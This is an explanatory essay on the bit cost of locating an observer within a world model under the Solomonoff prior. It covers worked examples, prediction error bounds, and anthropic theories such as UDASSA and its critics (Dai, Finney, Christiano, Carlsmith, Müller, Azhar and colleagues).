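# The cost of locating oneself within a world model

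## What must be described before a world model predicts an observation

To predict its own observations, an agent needs a theory of its world and a description of where it is and how its sensors turn the state of the world into readings. Even a correct theory isn't enough on its own, because it covers everything that happens everywhere, while the agent sees only a small part of the world, from one place, through particular sensors. The number of bits the added description takes is the self-location cost. It matters to any agent that favors hypotheses with shorter descriptions, because the extra bits can change which hypothesis is shortest. The problem arises in anthropic reasoning (inference from the fact that one is a particular observer), in the theory of idealized learning agents, and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards.

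A hiker set down at random in a mountain range, with a perfect map of every lake and path, cannot tell from the map alone whether there is water behind the next ridge. The hiker also needs to know their position and heading, and how to read contour lines, since a hillside looks nothing like the brown rings that represent it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter made the same point about theories of physics in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), writing that a perfect map "is useless unless you know where you are".

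Philosophers had noticed this gap thirty years earlier. John Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, imagined two lost campers who trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. Both would mark the same sentences in the book as true, so no list of impersonal sentences captures their disagreement. David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, went further and imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Each would still learn something by finding out. Lewis concluded that in a belief of this kind the believer ascribes a property to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain, rather than picking out a possible world. Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, describes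 the special status of such beliefs as the received view, though some philosophers remain sceptical. On either view, a reader needs to know his own position as well as the guidebook's contents to predict what he will see.

### Programs, bits and the Solomonoff prior

Algorithmic information theory measures the missing information in bits. In this theory, a program is a finite string of bits that a universal machine (a computer able to run any program) turns into output. The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. This length is also called its Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$.

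In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to say how much an agent should believe each hypothesis before it has seen any data. The Solomonoff prior gives every program of length $L$ the weight $2^{-L}$, which is the chance of hitting on that exact program by flipping a fair coin $L$ times. No program may be the beginning of another, and this keeps the weights from adding up to more than one. In the notation of Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, the prior probability that the observations begin with the string $x$ is

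$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is the universal machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and the sum runs over every program whose output starts with $x$. To predict, the agent divides: the probability that $a$ comes next is $M(xa)/M(x)$. In effect it throws out the programs that have already got something wrong and averages the rest by weight.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the difference in length between two hypotheses determines their starting odds. A hypothesis 10 bits longer than its rival starts at odds of 1 to 1,024. If it is 20 bits longer, the odds are about 1 to a million, and if it is 30 bits longer, about 1 to a billion.

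*A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021) uses the example of a robot whose webcam records 1,920 by 1,080 pixels in 32-bit colour at 60 frames a second. The string $x$ is that video feed, at about four gigabits a second. A program gets weight only if it prints what the camera shows, so a program that computes and prints the complete history of the universe gets none, even if the history is true.

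All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. If one machine can imitate another using a 200-bit interpreter, any program for the second also runs on the first with at most 200 extra bits. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the general result that changing the machine shifts description lengths by at most an additive constant, which becomes a multiplicative constant on the prior. The constant does not grow with the data, but it can be large. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any behaviour, in any environment, is optimal under the prior of some suitably contrived machine. People who count bits in practice usually assume something like an ordinary programming language, though the theory does not require this.

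The prior is also impossible to compute. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short version of an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable method can learn every computable pattern, and anyone using the Solomonoff prior has to approximate it.

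### An agent on the outside

Theorists mostly use this prior with a Cartesian agent, which they model as separate from its environment and connected to it only by an observation channel and an action channel. The standard example is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI assigns weight $2^{-L}$ to every program that takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards, drops the programs that conflict with its history, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the rest. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player.

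*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents of this type "dualistic" and contrasts them with agents that are smaller than their environment and made of the same sort of parts. AIXI cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, AIXI belongs to a harder class of computation than any environment among its hypotheses.

AIXI is modelled as an agent outside the world, with no location in it, but the programs it uses to predict its observations may still have to specify one. AIXI accepts any program that reproduces those observations. If the agent really sits in a lawful physical world, a very good way to reproduce them is to simulate that world and read off the signal at one spot, so the program must specify where that spot is.

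### World program, bridge rule and index

Such a program splits into three parts. The world program generates the world, and consists of the laws together with the starting conditions. The bridge rule translates states of the world into sensor readings; it might say, for instance, that a dark tile under the sensor produces a 1. The index picks out the place, the time and the observer. The length of the hypothesis is then

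$$L(\text{hypothesis}) = L(\text{world program}) + L(\text{bridge rule}) + L(\text{index})$$

and the last two terms together make up the self-location cost. To pick one item out of $N$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 N$ bits, which is why an index can stay short in a very big world (Hutter estimates about 75 bits to single out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed).

The sum is an upper limit on the description length of the observations, up to the few bits needed to join the three parts. The universal machine doesn't require a program to be divided this way, and a program whose parts share code may be shorter.

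A small example shows how the terms trade off. Two hypotheses, World A and World B, both reproduce every reading an agent has had so far. World A has simple 30-bit laws that run on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells for 1,024 steps. The agent sits at an arbitrary cell, which takes 20 bits to name because the grid has $2^{20}$ cells, and its readings start at an arbitrary step, which takes another 10 bits. World B has clumsier 55-bit laws, but they put the agent at the origin at step 0, assumed to be the machine's default, so its location takes no bits to specify. Both worlds use the same 12-bit bridge rule.

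| Part of the hypothesis | World A (bits) | World B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| World program | 30 | 55 |
| Bridge rule | 12 | 12 |
| Index: which cell | 20 | 0 |
| Index: which step | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 67 |

Based on the laws alone, the prior favours World A by 25 bits, or about 34 million to 1, but including the index makes it favour World B by 5 bits, or 32 to 1. The agent ends up believing in the more complicated physics because its own location takes fewer bits to specify in that world.

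This result depends on the size of World A but not on the bridge rule, which adds the same 12 bits to both hypotheses. World A's grid has about a billion combinations of cell and step. The two worlds would tie if it had $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, and World A would be favored if it had fewer.

The 72 bits specify a single place and time in World A. If the agent's readings so far would look the same from 32 different positions there, then 32 hypotheses fit the data, their weights add up, and the two worlds have equal weight. Before any data come in, all the positions in World A together weigh $2^{-42}$, because describing the laws and the bridge rule takes 42 bits. The 30 bits for the index then appear as the data rule out every position but one. An ordinary Bayesian would reach the same figure by saying that if the agent were placed at random in World A, these readings would have a probability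 of about one in a billion.

Choosing a different universal machine could also easily reverse a 5-bit lead. The example shows the direction in which the index shifts the comparison, but the verdict would be robust only with a much larger gap or an argument for a particular machine.

### What the cost does to prediction error

A handicap like this does little total harm to an agent's predictions if the agent uses the exact prior. This follows from an inequality that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls dominance: a weighted average of hypotheses gives any data at least as much probability as one hypothesis gives them, multiplied by that hypothesis's weight. Taking logarithms gives a bound on a predictor's loss, which is the sum of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to each thing that then happened. Sterkenburg shows that on every possible sequence, the average's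 loss exceeds that of a hypothesis of weight $w$ by at most $-\log_2 w$ bits. For World A the bound is 72 bits over all time, of which 42 come from self-location.

Solomonoff's own bound, from 1978, concerns squared error. If a computable process $\mu$ generates the observations, then, as Chernov and colleagues state it,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E} \sum_{x_t} (M_t - \mu_t)^2 \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2$$

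Here $M_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the probabilities that the prior and the true process assign to the next observation, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over what the true process might produce. The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite limit, so the errors must shrink toward zero. In World A the limit is 72 × 0.693, or about 50. Knowing the bridge rule and the index in advance would lower it to about 21.

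The self-location cost is therefore a fixed number of bits, counted once, and data that distinguish the hypotheses eventually outweigh it. Suppose World A is true but starts five bits behind World B, and World B gives each new reading half the probability that World A does. Each reading then shifts the odds one bit toward World A. The two are level after five readings, and World A leads by 1,024 to 1 after fifteen. If both worlds are deterministic, the data settle the question faster, because the first reading that World B gets wrong eliminates it. Even a self-location cost of 42 bits looks negligible compared with four gigabits of video a second.

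The bound can be far too pessimistic. Chernov and colleagues describe a sequence that repeats one random 512 by 512 pixel image forever. The bound allows millions of errors on this sequence, although any sensible predictor detects the repetition after a few frames. The errors that the bound allows may also come early or very late, because a prior this general permits no useful guarantee about accuracy at any particular moment.

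It also holds only for the exact prior, which nobody can compute. Motivated by neural networks trained to predict sequences, Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors that come close to the ideal. Let $\eta$ be the predictor's expected extra loss in bits, averaged under the prior. The bound on squared error in an environment $\mu$ then grows from order $K(\mu)$ to order $K(\mu) + \eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, and for infinitely many environments some approximation has an error that large. To show this, they take a beginning that the ideal predictor gives a very low probability and replace the predictions that follow it with coin flips. This adds very little loss on average, because that beginning hardly ever occurs. In the one environment where it always occurs, the predictions remain coin flips for a very long time.

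For the 72 bits of World A, the factor $2^{72}$ is about 5 × 10²¹, so a shortfall of a billionth of a bit allows errors in the trillions. Each additional bit of index doubles the factor. This is a worst case, and Li and Teng also prove that the extra error is only of order $\eta$ when averaged over environments by prior weight. But an agent at an arbitrary spot in a large world is in an environment with a long description, and such environments get very little weight in that average.

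### Hypotheses that agree on all past data

Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they give it different probabilities. World A and World B have agreed about every reading so far, so the odds between them are the same as at the start, no matter how many years of data have come in. If they differ for the first time about the next reading, the agent will give World B's prediction a probability of 32/33, or 97 percent, only because the prior favors World B by five bits.

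Hutter points out that for every model, one can construct a rival that behaves identically in the past but makes different predictions from some chosen year on. The prior normally gives such rivals little weight, because a program that switches to different behavior on a certain date needs extra bits to specify both the date and the new behavior. The index that locates the agent within the model also takes bits, and this can weaken the protection. A rival whose laws take 25 more bits to describe should have far less weight than the original model, but if its index is 30 bits shorter, its total description is 5 bits shorter, and the agent's best guess about tomorrow becomes whatever the rival predicts.

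If World B is wrong, the agent makes one confident mistake the first time the two worlds disagree, then drops World B. Another hypothesis that shares World B's advantage but doesn't disagree with World A until a year later would not be ruled out then, and would cause a second mistake when it does disagree. The error bound limits the total error from such mistakes, but they can still happen when a great deal depends on the prediction, and a single one can do permanent harm if the agent is about to do something irreversible.

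## Late 1990s onward: weighting observers by the length of their description

Every position in a world has an index of some length, so the Solomonoff prior can be used to weight observers as well as laws. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed this use in 1998. That January he had founded the everything-list, a mailing list for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (Dai, 1998) suggested opening questions, including what probability a person should assign to being in each universe.

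Dai gave his own answer in June, in *possibilities for I and Q* (1998). He considered all the finite binary strings that represent one observer at one instant. The first of his several options was to give each string a probability proportional to its universal prior. Writers on the subject now use "observer-moment" for one observer at one instant, with everything that observer experiences then.

The proposal dealt with a puzzle that several members of the list had noticed. A short program that counts upward in binary eventually prints every finite pattern, including one that matches a human mind in every detail. If short programs deserve the most weight, people should apparently conclude that the counter produced them. Hal Finney (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, explained Dai's solution, which is to count the information needed both to create the mind and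 to locate it in the program's output. If a mind's state takes a million bits to write out, an index that picks it out of the counter's output also takes about a million, so the counter saves nothing even if it is only twenty bits long.

Finney, a programmer, applied the same reasoning to a vat of water. Someone who picked the right few molecular collisions out of billions could find a pattern that matches the firing of a person's neurons. But the program that selects those collisions would need to contain something like a full simulation of the brain, so the vat adds almost nothing to that person's weight.

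Finney later named the view UDASSA and wrote it up in *Summary of UDASSA*. The name joins "universal distribution", another term for the Solomonoff prior, to "absolute self-selection assumption", the rule that you should regard your present observer-moment as a random selection from all the observer-moments there are. To apply the rule, encode an observer-moment as a string of bits $x$, for instance by scanning the brain into some standard format. Its weight is

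$$m(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-\ell(p)}\;\approx\;2^{-K(x)}$$

where the sum runs over every program that prints exactly $x$ and stops. The shortest program contributes so much of the sum that $2^{-K(x)}$ comes within a constant factor of the total. The shorter an observer-moment's description, the likelier you are to be in it. Finney strongly suspected that for beings like us most of the weight comes from programs that generate a universe and then select an observer inside it. These programs have the same three parts as before (world program, bridge rule and index), and two people in the same world differ only in their self-location cost.

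Paul Christiano, who later became an AI alignment researcher, arrived at the same view independently. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), he applied a complexity prior directly to experiences, in contrast to the usual procedure of applying it to universes and then counting the observers in each by a separate rule. Dai commented that weighting experiences this way had been his main approach to anthropic reasoning before he gave it up, and Christiano added a note crediting him.

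### The cost of picking one observer out of N

Suppose a world contains $N$ similar observers. A program can run the world, search it for observers of this kind, put them in a list and print number $k$. The search routine takes some fixed number of bits, $c$. The number $k$ takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, because the program has the whole list and can work out how many bits to read. No other numbering does better on average. The weights $2^{-\ell_k}$ of the $N$ indices, like those of programs, add up to at most one, and under that limit their average length is at least $\log_2 N$. The description of one observer therefore has length

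$$L(\text{world program}) + c + \log_2 N$$

Multiplying the number of observers by 1000 adds $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits to each observer's description, which divides each observer's weight by 1000. The total weight of the world therefore stays at $2^{-(L+c)}$, where $L$ is the length of the world program, however many observers the world contains.

This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption implies. The assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the observers who count as relevantly like you. Bostrom (2001) examined it in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. Its main competitor, the self-indication assumption, is that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. In its usual form, it makes a world with ten times as many observers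 ten times as probable.

UDASSA can also behave like the self-indication assumption if the index specifies a location. If a world has $V$ combinations of place and time, specifying one takes $\log_2 V$ bits, whether observers are common or rare. The combined weight of $N$ observers with the same experiences is then $N \cdot 2^{-(L+c'+\log_2 V)}$, which is proportional to $N$, where $c'$ is the length of the routine that reads off a location. In the earlier example, World A's 32 matching positions offset its five-bit disadvantage in this way.

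Both kinds of program exist and their weights add up, so UDASSA's behavior depends on which kind has the larger total weight. If $V$ is $2^{30}$ and the search routine is 25 bits longer than the location routine, the programs that use a location index have more total weight once the world has more than $2^5$, or 32, matching observers. UDASSA acts roughly like self-sampling below that number and roughly like self-indication above it.

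### Doomsday

According to the doomsday argument, people have systematically underestimated the risk of human extinction in the near future. Suppose you learn that you are about the 100 billionth human, and that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. If you are a random sample from all of them, you are 1,000 times more likely to have such an early rank if the total is 200 billion, so learning your rank should shift the odds toward early extinction by a factor of 1,000.

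The self-indication assumption cancels the shift, because your existence already favours the larger population by the same factor. When Bostrom and Dai discussed the argument in April 1999, Bostrom objected that if the existence of infinitely many people has any prior probability, the assumption makes it certain before any observation. Dai (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, replied that his own version of the assumption cancels the shift when all observers have equal measure, which his proposal does not require.

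Under UDASSA, the result again depends on the index. A program that lists all humans and picks one needs about 37.5 bits for the smaller population and 47.5 for the larger, and this ten-bit difference is the doomsday argument. A program that counts forward from the first human needs the same number of bits in both worlds, because your number is the same in both. A program that locates you by place and date also needs the same number of bits in both, and if that program is the shortest, there is no doomsday argument.

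Counting forward takes some extra bits to mark where the number ends. One standard code uses 47 bits for the number 100 billion. If the two routines are equally long, the list takes fewer bits for the smaller population, and the two methods take about the same number for the larger one. For populations beyond that, counting forward takes fewer bits, and the number it needs doesn't rise. The penalty on long futures therefore stops growing at about ten bits, whereas under the self-sampling assumption it grows without limit.

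### Sleeping Beauty, worked twice

In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether, when she wakes, she should think the probability of heads is a half or a third.

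Issa Rice's wiki notes, *UDASSA*, derive both answers from the same theory. In the first calculation, one bit specifies the coin's result, and after tails a second bit specifies which of the two awakenings it is. The single awakening after heads therefore takes one bit to specify, and each awakening after tails takes two. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

In the second calculation, each awakening has a direct description of the same length, as when the index gives the coin's result and then the day. The day takes one bit even after heads, because the index must still distinguish Monday, when Beauty is awakened, from Tuesday, when she stays asleep. The four combinations of result and day each have weight 1/4. One contains no awakening, and heads accounts for one of the other three, so its probability is 1/3.

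| Observer-moment | Index counts awakenings (bits) | Index gives the day (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1 | 2 |
| Tails, Monday | 2 | 2 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Rice could not tell which calculation UDASSA supports, and nothing in the puzzle determines the answer. The notes also describe a more basic difficulty. Beauty cannot tell the awakenings apart, so all three are the same string $x$, and the formula gives that string a single total weight but no probability for heads. To repair this, Rice supposes that some unconscious part of Beauty's brain stores the number of the awakening, which makes the strings different even though she can't use the difference.

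### Boltzmann brains and infinite universes

Some cosmological theories predict a universe that lasts long enough for random fluctuations to form brains with false memories from scattered matter. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, and most of them fall apart at once. If enough of them share your present experiences, and each counts as much as an ordinary person, you are almost certainly one of them. Members of the everything-list knew the problem in a different form. In another post titled *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) admitted that it was puzzling to be so atypical as to live in a rich country, but noted that he was at least not "temporarily formed out of bouncing air molecules".

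UDASSA gives Boltzmann brains little weight because locating one takes a long description. Let $q$ be the probability that a fluctuation at a random location produces a brain with exactly your experiences. A universe with $V$ locations contains about $qV$ of these brains. An index that picks out a typical location has a weight of at most about $1/V$, so the brains' total weight is at most about $q$, however large the universe is. An ordinary observer whose index takes $k$ bits has weight $2^{-k}$, which is more than the total for all the matching Boltzmann brains if $k$ is smaller than $\log_2(1/q)$.

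For a brain state of a million random-looking bits, $\log_2(1/q)$ is at least about a million. Fewer than a thousand bits can specify any point and instant in the observable universe, down to the smallest lengths and times physicists discuss. If the laws are random, describing an ordinary observer also takes bits for the chance events recorded in its memory, but describing a Boltzmann brain takes bits for its entire memory. The argument relies on unequal weights. If every location in the universe took the same $\log_2 V$ bits to specify, an ordinary observer would have no more weight than a single fluctuation, and the more numerous kind of observer would have the greater total weight.

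Observers in an infinite universe must have unequal weights in any case. Dai had suggested to Bostrom that in such a universe you must be more likely, before any evidence, to be near the centre. In *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, Bostrom (1999) suspected that Dai was ruling out such universes by logic. Dai (1999) replied that the universe may well contain infinitely many observers, but you can't be equally likely to be any of them, because no uniform distribution exists over an infinite set of separate possibilities.

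One simple code for whole numbers shows how the index avoids this. It gives observer number 1 half the total weight, numbers 2 and 3 a quarter between them, numbers 4 to 7 an eighth between them, and so on forever. The first 1,023 observers hold 99.9 percent of the total. Some observer has to be number 1, and although other codes spread the weight more widely, it must tail off in all of them.

### Copies, landmarks and quantum branches

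Finney states in his summary that exact copies count, so an observer-moment has more weight the more copies of it there are. Christiano likewise held that running two simulations of a brain doubles the probability of the brain's experiences. In *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai had asked in 1999 whether it makes a difference if a second computer only copies the first one's state after every step, without running the program itself. If the index specifies a location, UDASSA counts both machines, because a short program can read the state off either. If the index instead lists the copies and picks one, all of them together have the weight of a single original.

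Christiano's test case was a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulated mind and then splits into two computers, each one atom thick. Counting minds gives one before the split and two after, but it is not obvious when the second appeared. If the index specifies atoms, the thick computer already had two descriptions, one for each layer, and the split does not change that number.

A drawback of this weighting is that a simulated person's weight depends on the thickness of the computer running the simulation. Dai asked whether such a person should be indifferent between moving to a thinner computer and letting a coin toss decide whether the simulation is shut off, even though the person would not notice the move. One reply is that the index may be a short program that finds the computer at an early time and then follows it. That program, and therefore the weight, barely changes when the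 machine loses a layer, whereas a real split requires one more bit to specify which half to follow.

If an index can locate a person by starting at a landmark and giving her distance from it, people near an easily described landmark have shorter indices. Saving ten bits multiplies a person's weight by about a thousand, although her experiences are no more vivid than anyone else's. Rice added that this weight would change as she walked around a park. Christiano accepted that the theory predicts such effects, but expected most of them to be small, because describing even a supermassive black hole in the language of physics takes a fair number of bits.

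Rice's notes discuss a case that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits to his former student Andy Drucker. A computer simulates a brain in encrypted form without ever decrypting it, and the only key is in another galaxy. Without the key, the computation looks like a shuffling of random strings. Under UDASSA, the simulated mind still has weight, but its index must specify where both the computer and the key are. If each location takes the same number of bits to specify, the mind's weight is roughly the square of what it would be for an unencrypted simulation.

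In the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe, and the Born rule gives each result a probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude. An index must specify the observer's branch. To agree with the Born rule, it must use three bits for a branch with probability 1/8, and in general $-\log_2 p$ bits for a branch with probability $p$. An index that numbered the branches would give two results equal weight even if one had a Born probability of 99 percent, which contradicts experiment.

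Christiano hoped that the number of short descriptions of an observer-moment would turn out to be proportional to the squared amplitude, and he would tentatively reject this version of the theory if it did not. His hope has some support because the total squared magnitude stays constant as a quantum state evolves. A program that selects branches by the square can therefore set the scale once, while a program that uses the plain magnitude needs another routine to correct it. This makes the program that uses the square shorter than one alternative, but it does not prove the proportionality.

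A commenter on Christiano's post objected that ten heads in a row is easier to describe than a typical mixed sequence, so people should see it more often than one time in 1,024. Christiano replied that the shortest description of an observer is a lawful universe plus a pointer to the observer, and that forcing ten coins to land heads requires adding an exception to the laws. The exception has some weight, so runs of heads become slightly more likely, as they do under ordinary Solomonoff induction.

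### Why Dai gave it up

Dai abandoned UDASSA before most people had heard of it, partly because it gives no distribution over future experience. Suppose a machine copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow. UDASSA assigns a weight to each of the three resulting people, but the weights don't determine whether you should expect to be the original with probability 1/2, because the first copying was an even split, or 1/3, because there are three of you. Nothing in the formula connects one observer-moment to the next. In 1999 Dai had been willing to accept this and to call the forward flow of consciousness an illusion. But people plan by asking what will happen to them, and UDASSA doesn't provide the probabilities they normally use to do so.

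A second argument, from 2007, is against using observer weights in decisions. Dai reposted it in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. A mad scientist has uploaded your brain to a computer and throws a ten-sided die. If it shows 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you. Every copy must then guess whether the die showed 0, all of them give the same answer, and a correct answer wins financial support for your family. Across the ten outcomes there are 100 equally weighted copies, and 91 of them are in the world where the die showed 0, so the self-selection assumption gives that result a probability of 0.91. Yet guessing "not 0" wins support for your family in nine of the ten outcomes. Dai would guess "not 0", and he concluded that his decisions should depend on the weight of the outcomes he can affect, not on the weight of his own observer-moment.

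Readers offered two replies. The first is that 0.91 may be the correct probability to believe even though the opposite bet is better, because the family collects once per world however many copies guessed right. This leaves Dai's concern in place, since the probability still doesn't settle the choice. The second is that UDASSA may never have implied 0.91. If specifying one copy out of 91 takes $\log_2 91$, or about 6.5, extra bits, the copies share the weight of one person and the probability is 0.1. This holds only for an index that lists the copies.

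Dai also objected to the universal distribution itself. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own distribution, and he could not imagine what would justify picking one. Christiano, when asked in 2011, said he had no idea how to choose either. Computation is also a small part of mathematics, and a prior over programs gives no weight to a world that no program can generate. Dai tried replacing programs with descriptions in set theory and met the same problems. He worried that an AI built on the prior would never accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever it observed.

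Dai instead stopped asking which observer he was. In a 2001 thread, *no need for anthropic reasoning*, he imagined a non-sentient oracle built to pursue some goal. The oracle belongs to no reference class of conscious observers, but it can still use a theory of everything by evaluating each choice as if all its instances were to make it. This idea became part of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy with the best overall results without first updating on its own position. In the die game, the agent adds up the worlds in which its family gets the money. The remaining weights can express how much the agent cares about each outcome, so Dai no longer thought that one objectively correct set was necessary.

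Christiano kept the observer weights. He explained that his own preferences are between probability distributions over experiences, so he needs such a distribution before he can choose anything.

### The world and the claw

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined UDASSA at length in 2021 and pointed to two assumptions that its supporters had made without much argument. The first is that the shortest program for your observations simulates a world and then uses a bridge rule and index to extract the observations from it. The second is that the code for the world is separate from the code for the extraction, so that one can hold the world fixed and compare the extraction code alone.

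Carlsmith found the first assumption more plausible than the second. A program may save bits by using the same code twice. Suppose the laws of physics are encoded as a string $s$, and the claw also reads $s$ as coordinates. Specifying that location then takes almost no extra bits, so anyone there gets far more weight than everyone else. Nobody believes that people live at coordinates given by the code for the laws of physics, but the prior favors this, and nobody can list all the tricks of this kind.

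He granted both assumptions but objected that equally real people get unequal weights. In his version of the prior, each extra symbol divides the weight by three, so you are three times as likely to be the person in room 1 as an identical person in room 2, whose room number is one binary digit longer. Someone who believes this will accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2, because at three-to-one odds it gains $5 on average. But if both people take the bet, they always lose $40 between them.

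A supporter can answer that the weights measure how much to care about each person, not where anyone is likely to be. Carlsmith granted that this would make the view a little less strange as metaphysics, but he found it ethically dubious, since it means caring less about a person's suffering because of the number on a door. A supporter can also answer that the true shortest claw wouldn't use door numbers. Carlsmith agreed, but pointed out that whichever claw is shortest will favour some people for reasons no better than a door number.

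He also objected more broadly that nobody knows which rule for picking out an observer is shortest. He described a coin toss that creates ten people on heads and ninety on tails, in rooms that differ in many irrelevant ways. Self-indication gives heads a probability of 1/10, and self-sampling gives 1/2. Under UDASSA, the probability depends on which feature of the rooms makes someone easiest to pick out. He also wondered why he was not a quark, since a bridge rule that reads off particles should be much shorter than one that picks out observers. He credited the theory with handling infinite worlds, and possibly cases where it is unclear how to count minds, but concluded that people have almost no idea how it answers anthropic questions. The two calculations for Sleeping Beauty support his conclusion, even though that puzzle is far simpler than any question about the real universe.

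### Müller: observer states without a world

Markus Müller, a physicist at the Institute for Quantum Optics and Quantum Information in Vienna, starts from the distribution over future experience that Dai found missing. His *Law without law* (2017) does not assume an external world. Müller represents an observer's state at a given moment as a string of bits, and his one postulate is that universal induction determines the chances of what the observer sees next. In the notation of the Solomonoff prior, the chance that state $y$ follows a history $x$ is roughly $M(xy)/M(x)$.

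This prior favours short programs, so an observer will, with high probability, have experiences that fit a simple computable law. Müller proves that an outside world running on such a law will appear to the observer to exist. Müller (2024) extends the argument to a shared world. An observer, Abby, has experiences that a simple process $\mu$ describes well, and in her apparent world she meets Bambi. The process gives probabilities for what Abby will see Bambi do, and universal induction on Bambi's own states gives probabilities for what Bambi will see. Müller gives conditions under which the two sets of probabilities agree, so that Abby and Bambi can treat the world as shared.

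The theory dissolves the Boltzmann brain problem in its usual form, because what you should expect depends on your states so far and not on how many fluctuations elsewhere have the same states. It also gives definite probabilities when an observer is copied. If each act of copying splits the chances evenly, the original in Dai's example has probability 1/2 and the two later copies have 1/4 each, whereas an absolute weighting that treated all three alike would give each 1/3.

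Self-location still takes bits in Müller's theory. The process $\mu$ has to produce Abby's states in particular, so if its shortest description runs a world, that description also contains a bridge rule and an index for Abby. Both increase $K(\mu)$, which limits the total prediction error in Solomonoff's bound. The index therefore makes Müller's observer take longer to learn the law. The choice of universal machine matters as much in this theory as it did in Dai's.

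Müller has more recently argued that physics needs something of this kind. The standard way to predict an observation, as he describes it in *Algorithmic idealism* (2026), is to determine your location in the world, model how the world evolves, and read off the part that concerns you. This fails when the experiment duplicates the observer. In one thought experiment, which Müller draws from work with Caroline Jones, a machine in a closed laboratory copies a physicist named Freya. Her colleague Wigner asks which side of the room she is on, and the machine destroys the copy that answers more slowly. Wigner, who doesn't know about the copying, assumes that a single fact about Freya's observation existed all along, but for a while there were two Freyas and no such fact. Even a complete physical description of the laboratory would not give Freya a probability for what she will see. Müller's essay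 *Algorithmic Idealism* raises the same question through the case of a dying person who has paid a company to scan them for simulation after death and wants to know what to expect.

### Equal weights for matching observers

In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026), Feraz Azhar, Alan Guth and Mohammad Hossein Namjoo take nearly the opposite approach, assuming an external world and not weighting observers by the length of their description. Guth helped found the theory of cosmic inflation, which may imply a universe far larger than the part anyone can observe. Under their principle of self-locating indifference, an observer should calculate probabilities as if she were chosen at random, with equal chances, from all the observers at an instant who share her subjective state. That state includes everything she believes about herself and her surroundings, true or false.

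A theory gives each possible universe $U$ a probability $P(U)$. If $n(U)$ observers in that universe share the subjective state, and a proposition is true of $n_{\text{true}}(U)$ of them, then the observer's probability for the proposition is

$$\frac{\sum_U P(U)\,n_{\text{true}}(U)}{\sum_U P(U)\,n(U)}$$

In their example, the first universe has probability 1/3 and contains one matching observer, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second has probability 2/3 and contains two, one of whom will have a heart attack. The formula gives a heart attack probability of $(1/3 + 2/3)/(1/3 + 4/3)$, or 60 percent. Suppose all three observers' indices would be equally long, except that the healthy observer in the second universe lives near a landmark that shortens hers by five bits. UDASSA then multiplies her weight by 32, and the probability of a heart attack falls to about 4.5 percent.

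Azhar and colleagues defend equal weights partly by arguing that, if the theory is correct, equal weights maximize the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. This supports Carlsmith's complaint on behalf of the person in room 2. An observer who follows UDASSA expects to have a short index, so where most observers have long ones, most of those who reason this way will be wrong.

The formula gives heads a probability of 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, since the coin is fair and tails has twice as many matching observers. It also blocks the doomsday argument when both futures are possible outcomes of one theory. Your subjective state includes your approximate birth rank, and the same number of people have that rank whether humanity ends early or late, so the odds of the two futures don't change.

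Azhar and colleagues reject the label "self-indication assumption" for this way of counting observers, although it resembles that assumption. They weight universes by their number of observers only within a single theory. When comparing theories, they don't let a theory gain credibility by adding a huge number of people. UDASSA doesn't make this distinction, because it uses one prior for both the choice of theory and the choice of observer.

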